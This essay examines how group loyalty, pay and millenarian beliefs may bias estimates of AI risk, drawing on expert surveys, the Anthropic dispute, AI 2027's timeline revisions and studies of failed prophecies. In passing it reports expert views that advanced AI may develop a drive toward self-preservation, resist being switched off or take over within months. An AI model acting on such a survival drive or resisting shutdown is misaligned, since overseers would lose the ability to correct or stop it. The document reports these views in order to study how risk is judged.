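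These debaters had not chosen their side, and they might have to argue the opposite in the next round. If they could partly persuade themselves in one afternoon, a company's lobbyist or a campaign's spokesman could do so over several years, even without a large salary.

### The camps in AI

People on both sides of the argument about AI have friends whose respect for them depends partly on how high they think the risk is. In some companies and university departments, a researcher who brings up extinction may seem gullible, and "doomer" is an insult. In parts of the safety movement, a low estimate may seem naive, or like an excuse for taking an AI laboratory's money. Members of that movement often work, live and socialise together, so changing their minds could strain their friendships and home lives as well as their working relationships.

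Groups don't always push their members towards extremes. A laboratory that advertises its concern for safety may expect its staff to worry about catastrophe, but not so much that they want to stop work. A group can also reward dissent. For example, a safety researcher with an unusually low estimate of the risk may receive more invitations to speak because of it.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts in the other cluster see AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and they expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The table gives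 average answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

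Clusters like these would appear even if nobody cared what their friends thought. An expert who believes AI will never have its own goals has good reason to believe that people can switch it off, and therefore to worry less about catastrophe. The camps also agree on much. Most experts in all three groups thought technical researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously, and people in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

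The experts varied widely in how well they knew the arguments for concern. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. The safety researchers knew less about some standard topics in machine learning.

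Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read it, and people who join the safety movement pick up its vocabulary from their friends. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was also fairly weak, at 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages to read, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news story, and none clearly changed people's views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result gives no sign that ignorance of the arguments is the main reason for scepticism.

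Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and at most about ten participants were safety researchers. Most of those researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, which also paid for the survey. Their average answers may therefore reflect one circle of acquaintances more than safety researchers in general.

### The split over Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the available money and time. For most of its history, the company counted safety researchers among its closest allies.

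Some prominent allies broke with Anthropic in the months before it went public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned over safety in September 2026. On the day the shares began trading, he joined more than 100 people outside its headquarters in a protest demanding a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company is trying to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially.

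Both sides agree that AI could be catastrophic, and Anthropic warned investors of this in its own prospectus. They disagree about whether Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely by building advanced AI carefully or more likely by building it at all. Its employees have a social reason to believe that their work helps. A critic who has publicly broken with them has a reason to believe that the work does harm, especially if the critic's remaining friends agree. Adler's remark shows how hard it is to judge opinion outside one's own circle, because the researchers he knows are unlikely to be typical of all researchers.

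Anthropic's critics may have changed their minds for good reasons. The company has grown from a small group of safety researchers to more than 5,000 employees, and its systems have become far more capable. Somebody who trusted it in 2021 could reasonably distrust it now. Breaking with old friends is also a personal sacrifice, so it is evidence of sincerity, as giving up shares would be. A critic's judgment would be more suspect if their estimate of the danger from Anthropic rose only after the friendships had ended.

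### Colleagues compared with shares

Some people in the field think that friends and colleagues bias researchers more than equity does. This is plausible, because researchers live with their colleagues' opinions every day, while the share price may matter to them mainly when they sell. No study has directly compared the two effects.

The table converts the results into odds, assuming that people would be right half the time if the answer had nothing to do with their loyalties. The last column is again the square root of the one before it.

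| Evidence | Difference in correct answers | Ratio of odds between opposite sides | One side compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnaro and colleagues, five political topics | 9 points | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Kahan and colleagues, low numeracy | 25 points | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Kahan and colleagues, high numeracy | 45 points | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Hemesath and Tepe, parking permits, strongest attitudes | about 40 points | 5.4 | 2.3 |

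The figure of 1.2 deserves the most weight, because it comes from the largest of these samples and hardly changes after allowing for prior beliefs. A reasonable guess is that belonging to a camp changes the odds a person gives by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, with 3 as a generous upper limit. If group loyalty has raised an unpaid campaigner's estimate to 60%, she would otherwise have said 47% to 56%, or 33% at the lowest. An academic whose estimate it has lowered to 2% would otherwise have said 2.4% to 3.4%, or 6% at most.

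These factors are no larger than the 1.5 to 2 for a paid position, so the experiments don't support the claim that colleagues matter more than money. They don't refute it either, because the participants answered alone and online, with no friendships at risk, and the pressure is probably stronger in an office or a shared house. For a paid employee, the two ranges partly reflect the same effect, because the experiments on pay also gave people a side to argue for. Multiplying the two factors would therefore probably correct too much.

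Field's survey weakly supports the claim. If money were the main influence, academics should differ sharply from people in industry, who usually earn more and may own shares. The average answers of these two groups differed by only 0.3 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, while those of academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7. But selection could also explain this pattern, and many people in industry own no shares in a leading laboratory.

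Former employees could provide a better test, since they lose daily contact with colleagues but often keep their shares. If their estimates of AI risk rose within a year of leaving while their holdings stayed the same, that would suggest that colleagues had influenced their estimates more than money had. Researchers would need estimates from before the resignations, because people who are already worried are more likely to leave. They would also need to collect both sets of estimates anonymously, in case former staff had only become freer to speak.

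### Signs of group bias in a person or a forum

One sign of group bias is that a person's estimate changes soon after they change friends or employers. Suppose a researcher puts the risk from AI at 30% while working at a safety charity and at 8% a year after joining an AI laboratory. She may have adopted her new colleagues' opinion. She may also have learned something from seeing the laboratory's systems up close, or have changed her mind first and moved for that reason. Dated statements from before the move can help separate these explanations, and so can her reasons if she can name a fact she didn't know before.

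Agreeing with one's camp on largely unrelated questions is also suspicious. For example, a low estimate of extinction risk has no obvious bearing on whether AI systems could ever suffer. But some opinions that seem separate share a cause. Someone who expects progress to stall soon has a reason to worry less about extinction, unemployment and AI-designed weapons. In Field's survey, opinions on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern were only weakly related to opinions on risk, so the experts weren't simply adopting all of a camp's opinions.

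People sometimes reject an argument because of who made it. One of Field's respondents dismissed a forecast based on past trends by writing that "anyone with a scientific brain" knows you can't do that. The remark also implies that people who accept the forecast aren't proper scientists. The criticism may still be right. Considering the source is also reasonable when time is short, and Kahan and colleagues note that people usually learn about science by working out whom to trust. The habit becomes a problem if someone never checks whether a distrusted source was right about anything.

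On a forum, readers may vote down posts that disagree with the majority, or demand much stronger evidence from them. This could be group bias, but regular members may also have answered the same objection many times, and some unpopular posts are bad. A fairer test compares these posts with equally weak ones that support the majority. If a sloppy argument that AI will cause a catastrophe gets 200 upvotes and an equally sloppy argument against it gets abuse, the quality of the arguments can't explain the difference. The same test works on a forum where most members are accelerationists.

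Close agreement within a forum may mean that members are copying one another, that dissenters have stopped posting, or that everyone has read the same good evidence. In each case the members' estimates are not independent, so fifty members who all say 40% may provide little more information than five. If former members left because they disagreed, their estimates are worth finding, although they may also have a grudge against the group or a new group to please.

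## Recognising the effect of salvation and doomsday beliefs

Some people build their lives around the expectation that AI will end ageing and poverty, or end humanity. Such millenarian beliefs, in which total rescue or ruin is near, are far older than computers. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes compared Christian, Buddhist, Islamic and Marxist versions and looked for the same patterns in predictions about technology.

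### Four errors

Hughes begins with three Christian views of how a golden age will come. Premillennialists expect the world to get much worse until God steps in, and they generally think human effort can't change the timing. Postmillennialists think people must first build a better world themselves. Amillennialists think the golden age has already begun inside some institution, such as the Church. Marxists have held secular versions of all three views. Some waited for capitalism to collapse on its own, Leninists thought a revolutionary party had to lead the way, and some admirers of Stalin abroad thought paradise already existed in the Soviet Union.

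Hughes uses this history to identify four errors to watch for in any forecast of catastrophe or rescue. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Tendency | What the person believes | Error | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopian | History is heading for a wonderful outcome | Underestimates danger | An investor assumes that a system able to cure cancer will also be safe |
| Apocalyptic | A cataclysm is coming | Overestimates danger | A campaigner treats every new product as a step towards extinction |
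| Fatalist | Nothing people do will change the outcome | Ignores ways to reduce the risk | An engineer says that somebody will build it anyway |
| Messianic | One person, group or project has a unique part in saving the world | Trusts an elect few | Staff believe that only their laboratory, or only their campaign, can be trusted |

One person can make several of these errors. Someone who is sure AI will kill everyone, whatever governments do, is both apocalyptic and fatalist. Hughes thinks all four tendencies lead people to undervalue politics, which seems too slow and uncertain to someone expecting rescue or ruin within a few years. He adds that believers may regard a former ally with slightly different views as worse than an outright enemy. The bitterness between Anthropic and some of its old friends fits that description, though a serious disagreement about safety could also cause it.

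Hughes's evidence is historical and includes no measurements. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a psychological study in which people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent or ignore threats such as climate change and AI. This is a correlation, and no experiment has shown how much a millenarian belief shifts a risk estimate, so there is no factor for such beliefs to set beside the 1.5 to 2 for a paid position.

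### AI as rescue and as ruin

Scholars of religion have found these patterns in writing about AI for at least two decades. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford, 2021) identifies the two central predictions as human immortality and the technological singularity, a point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Believers expect from technology what Christians expect from the Second Coming. Each prediction also has a pessimistic version in which the same machines wipe people out.

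In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci compared the writings of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the writers are unhappy with the world and the human body as they are, and look forward to a new world where people will live in perfected bodies. In the modern version, people reach that world by uploading their minds into computers. Geraci also argued that such promises helped roboticists win prestige and research money, which gave those making them a professional stake as well as a spiritual one.

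Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* is the usual example from the optimists. He expects people to merge with superhuman machines and dates the singularity to 2045. As Hughes describes this story, people who take up life extension early will live long enough to be uploaded, and everyone else may be "left behind", as in Christian novels about the Rapture. Kurzweil jokes about the religious comparison by including a picture of himself holding a street prophet's placard. Most others who expect a singularity angrily reject the comparison and say they are extrapolating from data.

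The anthropologist Beth Singler studied a doomsday belief called Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on LessWrong in 2010. It imagines a future AI that punishes everybody who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Some readers were frightened, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. Singler compared the basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be so much worse than a life of needless piety. The example is vivid but doesn't represent pessimists' views well, because the usual case for AI risk doesn't depend on it and few safety researchers take it seriously.

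Optimists and pessimists can also make the same mistake. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned that robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines might destroy humanity, and he asked researchers to give up work on them. Hughes points out that Joy and Kurzweil agreed on which technologies were coming and how soon, and differed only on the outcome. We therefore can't tell whether their shared timetable was right by comparing their forecasts.

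### A true forecast can sound like a prophecy

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors set up a peaceful world government. The story follows the pattern of a prophecy, with a time of suffering followed by paradise. Thirty-one years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but no world government followed. Anyone who had dismissed the whole story in 1914 because it sounded religious would have been right about the paradise but wrong about the bombs. Similarly, Hughes thinks apocalyptic fear was fully justified during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

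Sounding like a prophecy counts against a forecast only if false forecasts sound that way more often than true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of false forecasts of disaster sound like prophecies and 60% of true ones do. Noticing the resemblance should then divide the odds that a forecast is true by 1.5, which would lower a risk estimate of 20% to 14%. The real difference may be smaller, because if AI could kill everyone within a few years, an honest description of that danger would also have to sound sudden, total and imminent.

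The failure of every past prediction of the end of the world, which sceptics often cite, is a reason to doubt predictions of AI catastrophe, but a weaker one than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Many of the past predictions also came from scripture or visions, so their failure is little evidence of what a machine can do.

A forecast's resemblance to salvation or doomsday beliefs can show where to look for a mistake. If a forecast gives its author's own organisation the leading part in saving the world, the claim that nobody else could do the job deserves a close look. Kurzweil's argument requires progress in computing to continue through wars and depressions, as he says it has so far. Hughes cites historians of technology who reply that Kurzweil leaves out trends that stalled. This objection is about evidence, and its strength doesn't depend on comparing Kurzweil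 to a prophet.

### The flood that never came

People who call a forecaster a cultist usually expect him to become more fervent when his date passes. This idea comes largely from one book, by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined her group undercover. When neither flood nor saucers arrived, Martin said she had received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

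In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists claimed that committed members kept their faith and began to seek converts, which they had avoided before. The book helped to launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with their actions or with other things they know, and may change a belief to relieve it. The psychologists also hinted that the early Christians had spread their faith after the crucifixion to relieve the same kind of discomfort.

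Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that the group had sought converts all along. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, had written to more than 50 editors and publishers in August. The researchers' own notes describe him and others "working, pounding, and forcing" to win over five teenagers before the predicted date of the flood. *When Prophecy Fails* also interprets similar events differently. When a salesman of cemetery plots called in early December, Martin explained her beliefs to him for over an hour. The book treats this as part of a period of little recruiting, but presents her hour-and-a-half lecture to an air force sergeant on 18 December as a sign of new zeal.

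The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, and she despaired. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Another observer faked messages from aliens. The group's behaviour that night is therefore poor evidence of how believers act when left alone.

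Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to collect her, and the group broke up. Kelly found no mention of the flood in 24 later volumes of her teachings. The evidence for his claim that belief dissolved is weaker. Martin and the Laugheads seem to have given up the date but kept their worldview. They went on believing in messages from aliens and studied them together in Latin America, and Kelly found no record that either Laughead took back the prediction.

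Later researchers studying other groups mostly did not see what Festinger described. A Pentecostal group that had prepared for disaster did not start recruiting afterwards, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates hurt recruiting. Many scholars of religion still hold that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) attributes this view to survivorship bias, because groups that lasted are easy to find, while groups that collapsed leave little trace. Kelly also rechecked the cases and found that, of five groups an influential 1985 review presented as survivors, two had disintegrated at once, one had lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of another.

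Critics of this argument think it gives too much weight to dates. They say most such groups rest on a whole body of belief and practice, so one wrong prediction needn't destroy them. The Jehovah's Witnesses and the Seventh-day Adventists both have roots in failed predictions and still flourish. Kelly concedes part of this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, which also argues that groups do better if their prophecy rests on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible rather than on a leader's private visions. Nobody has a complete list of groups that set a date, so the true survival rate is unknown.

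Laboratory results have also raised doubts about dissonance theory. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a test by 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the experimenters stressed that they were free to refuse, and others wrote one with little choice. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. The two groups' opinions did not differ significantly. Both groups moved further towards the essay's position than people who had written about something neutral. Arguing a case therefore does seem to shift opinion, as it did for the debaters described earlier, but dissonance may not be the reason.

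When a predicted date passes without the event, an AI forecaster may defend the prediction more loudly, but may just as well go quiet or keep the general view and drop the date. Those who go quiet are easy to forget, so forecasters as a group seem more stubborn than they are.

### A checklist for forecasts

The questions below help to separate a millenarian forecast from an ordinary one. They apply equally to promises of abundance and warnings of extinction.

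| Question | Ordinary forecast | Millenarian forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check it? | It names an event and a date | It says "soon", or only believers can recognise the signs |
| Could its reasons fail? | The forecaster says what evidence would change the estimate | Progress and setbacks both count as confirmation |
| What happened when a date passed? | The forecaster admitted the miss and changed the method or the probability | A new date appeared with the same certainty, or the event had happened invisibly |
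| Is there room for middling outcomes? | Delay, partial success and limited harm all get some probability | The only outcomes are paradise and ruin |

A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Some people bought generators, guns and food, and some Christians saw a sign of the end times. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and very little went wrong. Hughes thinks apocalyptic anxiety was put to good use here, though he notes that people still dispute whether all the work was necessary. A forecaster who says that a warning prevented a disaster should be able to show what people did to prevent it.

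### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil does well on the first question. In 1999 he published long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029, including human-level AI by 2029. His reasons could also be proved wrong, because they rest on measurable trends such as the falling price of computing.

His record on past dates is less reassuring. He rated 86% of his own predictions for 2009 as correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong later judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 false. He has kept his main dates despite those misses, and his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still gives 2029 and 2045. He also leaves little room for middling outcomes. He admits that machines could destroy humanity, but Hughes describes his outlook as uniformly utopian.

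The checklist measures how carefully someone handles evidence, so a forecaster with a mixed score can still be right. In 1999 most experts thought 2029 was absurdly early for human-level AI, and some serious forecasters now expect it before then. But a careless forecaster's confidence adds little to the evidence he offers.

### The revisions to AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most closely watched recent forecast, is a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. It has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates, by which they thought the event 50% likely, were somewhat later. Several newspapers treated 2027 as a firm prediction and then reported the later medians as a retreat.

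In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation of Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, published a history of their estimates, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every mental task.

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
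| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published accounts of their changing forecasts that critics could easily use against them, which few forecasters do. Kokotajlo's median forecast was about 2070 in 2018, and it fell from 2029 to 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI. Lifland writes that in 2021 he discounted early dates because people in AI safety were biased towards them or selected for believing in them. He thinks he moved his own median from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AI sooner. These are the signs of group influence described earlier, although both men may also have learned something from their new colleagues.

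Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%. They also listed misses. China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies had weaker security than the scenario assumed. Their largest error was about how much public attention AI would get.

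The estimates began to move earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

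They now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would rather have than its entire human research staff. Depending on the author, they put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research and provides no evidence that an AI that excels at research would quickly master everything else, which many sceptics doubt. He also thinks more computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration.

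The group does not seem to be clinging to its date. In 2025 it moved its forecast to later dates when the evidence pointed that way, which a group protecting a prophecy would have had little reason to do. One report then brought it most of the way back, and the subtitle of the November update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, reads like a claim of vindication. But the group gives reasons that outsiders can attack, and it said how badly its model had missed. It is not fatalistic either, since it wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

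They do less well in other respects. The milestones have changed from one update to the next, which makes the forecasts harder to compare. Since August they have also predicted what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so nobody could score the forecast if the pause they are asking for took place. The scenario has little room for middling outcomes, because superintelligence arrives in both endings. Their probabilities leave more room, at least on timing, since even the author who gives a 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts by the end of 2027 thinks there is a 35% chance that it will not.

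Other people revised their dates in the same weeks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects several examples, including the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Many of them were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. If there is no pause in AI development, it will be fairly clear by the end of 2027 whether the new forecasts were right.

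## Checking whether AI risk estimates follow their authors' stakes

If a paid position changes the odds a person gives for an AI catastrophe by a factor of 1.5 to 2, as the experiments on money suggest, surveys of AI experts should show it. For example, if academics put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, otherwise similar researchers whose employers profit from AI should put it at 5% to 7%, and those paid to warn about AI should put it at 14% to 18%. Several teams have surveyed large numbers of experts since 2024, but few asked for a probability of catastrophe, and fewer compared answers by employer.

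### University and company researchers

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran the survey between August and October 2024. About 670 of the respondents worked at universities and 210 at private companies.

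| Answer | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 55% | 63% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 10% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 75% | 80% |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |

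Company researchers were more optimistic on every measure, as we would expect if financial stakes influenced their views, but most of the gaps were modest. The odds of expecting a positive effect were 1.4 times as high among company researchers as among academics, but three times as high among men as among women (63% against 36%). The tables don't break down the results by employer and sex together, so some of the employer gap could reflect a higher share of men in companies.

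Company researchers are more confident than academics that companies will behave responsibly, and this is by far the largest gap between the two groups. Pew Research Center also reports that the groups had similar confidence in the government, so company researchers aren't just more trusting in general. They may be defending their employers, or they may have seen careful work that outsiders don't see. Academics have a stake too, because companies compete with them for staff and prestige.

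O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report on a larger survey from University College London. In the summer of 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 replies. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%). Another 4% named alignment and control, the problem of making AI do what people want. Adding these to existential risk, along with every other related category, such as "advanced AI" and "disempowerment", brings the total to 12% at most.

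The 3% figure is a poor measure of how likely these researchers think extinction is, since someone who puts it at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But the figure is useful for comparing employers. Karanam, who was the main person sorting the answers into categories, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it was about the same in universities and industry. This comparison is imprecise because only about 30 people outside universities can have named existential risk, so it could easily have missed a 1.5-fold difference.

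Researchers' beliefs about the technology made a clearer difference. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Employers did matter on some other questions. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and almost none named environmental damage as their main worry.

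One question came close to testing a financial interest directly. AI companies save a great deal of money if they can train their systems on other people's writing and pictures for free, so if money strongly shaped the opinions of ordinary researchers, the answers to this question would likely show it. Yet 43% of researchers in industry thought companies should need explicit permission from the creator, close to the 47% in universities.

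Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* notes that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers' worries may have changed a good deal since then.

### Surveys that asked about catastrophe

For years, most claims about AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk came from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed authors at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the median researcher gave about a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, though the wording varied. In 2023 the group randomly assigned its 2,778 participants different versions of the question. The median was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, but 10% for the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI. The second event is a subset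 of the first and can't be more likely, so the difference must have come from the wording.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they could predict the future, and they note that AI Impacts, which ran it, focuses on existential risk. Other critics objected to AI Impacts' funding, which has included grants from Open Philanthropy and other funders who worry about AI. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, published a reply on their methods in 2024. Her team's best defence is that it designed the survey to also draw answers from people with no special interest in AI risk. It invited everyone it could reach who had published at the chosen conferences, said little about the content in the invitation, and offered payment.

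That design limits a funder's influence on who replies, but not on which questions the team asks. The same concern applies to the London survey, whose organisers want policymakers to pay more attention to present harms than to speculative ones. They asked respondents for their single greatest worry, which produces a low figure for extinction. The AI Impacts team asked about extinction by name, which probably produces a higher one. Both questions are reasonable, but they suit the outlooks of the teams that chose them.

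*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, organised at MIT and the University of Queensland and run in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. After each round, the experts saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Assuming no new precautions, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

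Those numbers are not comparable with most people's "p(doom)", because a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues mention tournament forecasts that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of the large difference between the two sets of estimates comes from how they define a catastrophe.

The organisers report the estimates only in aggregate, not by employer. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) argues that anonymous answers and aggregate results limit the influence of individual interests. Anonymity removes most reasons to exaggerate to please a boss or a donor, but it doesn't correct sincere bias. Averaging reduces that bias only if some members' stakes raise their estimates and others' stakes lower them. If every member's stake had doubled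 their odds, the average would also be about double what it should be.

The risk ratings may be biased upward. Anyone who met the entry criteria could volunteer through a public form, and experts rated only the risks they specialised in, so a privacy researcher rated privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the many co-authors are from the bank. According to the paper, the bank had no influence on the data or the conclusions. It is also unclear whether a bank would want higher or lower ratings, since it both uses AI and loses money to AI-assisted fraud.

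### Anthropic's staff and the public

The sharpest contrast between people with and without a stake comes from Anthropic. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, polled in August 2026. On average, staff expected that AI could do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%.

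The company was three months from selling shares to the public, so its staff had an obvious financial reason to expect great things. But doubling the odds of every American in the survey would raise the 39% only to between 53% and 66%, depending on how widely their opinions vary. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes, unless this stake affects judgment far more than any stake in the experiments did.

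Experience is the most likely explanation. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans. Staff use the tools constantly and may see new systems before anyone else. Selection also matters, because few people who expect AI to stall join an AI company. PyTorchKR notes that the two groups rated AI's present abilities similarly, so they differ mainly over how fast it will improve.

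The survey also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. This goes against a simple explanation based on self-interest. If staff were protecting a flattering picture of their work, they might have predicted, for example, that AI would do most jobs while everyone stayed employed.

These findings concern abilities, jobs and economic growth, so they can't show whether staff underestimate the danger. Someone who expects very capable AI by 2030 has more reason both to hope for cures and to fear losing control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes public warnings by Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity this decade. The warnings came about two months before the flotation, when frightening investors could have cost the insiders a lot of money. Even if such warnings also work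 as advertising, they make it hard to argue that owning shares keeps every shareholder silent.

### Scoring forecasts against events

If one camp's stakes distort its judgment more, its forecasts should be less accurate. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but people who make one often also make shorter-term predictions that can be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were also more likely to have been to an effective altruism meetup (about 42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters).

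By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the shorter-term questions, and it found no significant overall difference in accuracy between superforecasters and domain experts. Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In one of these outcomes, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

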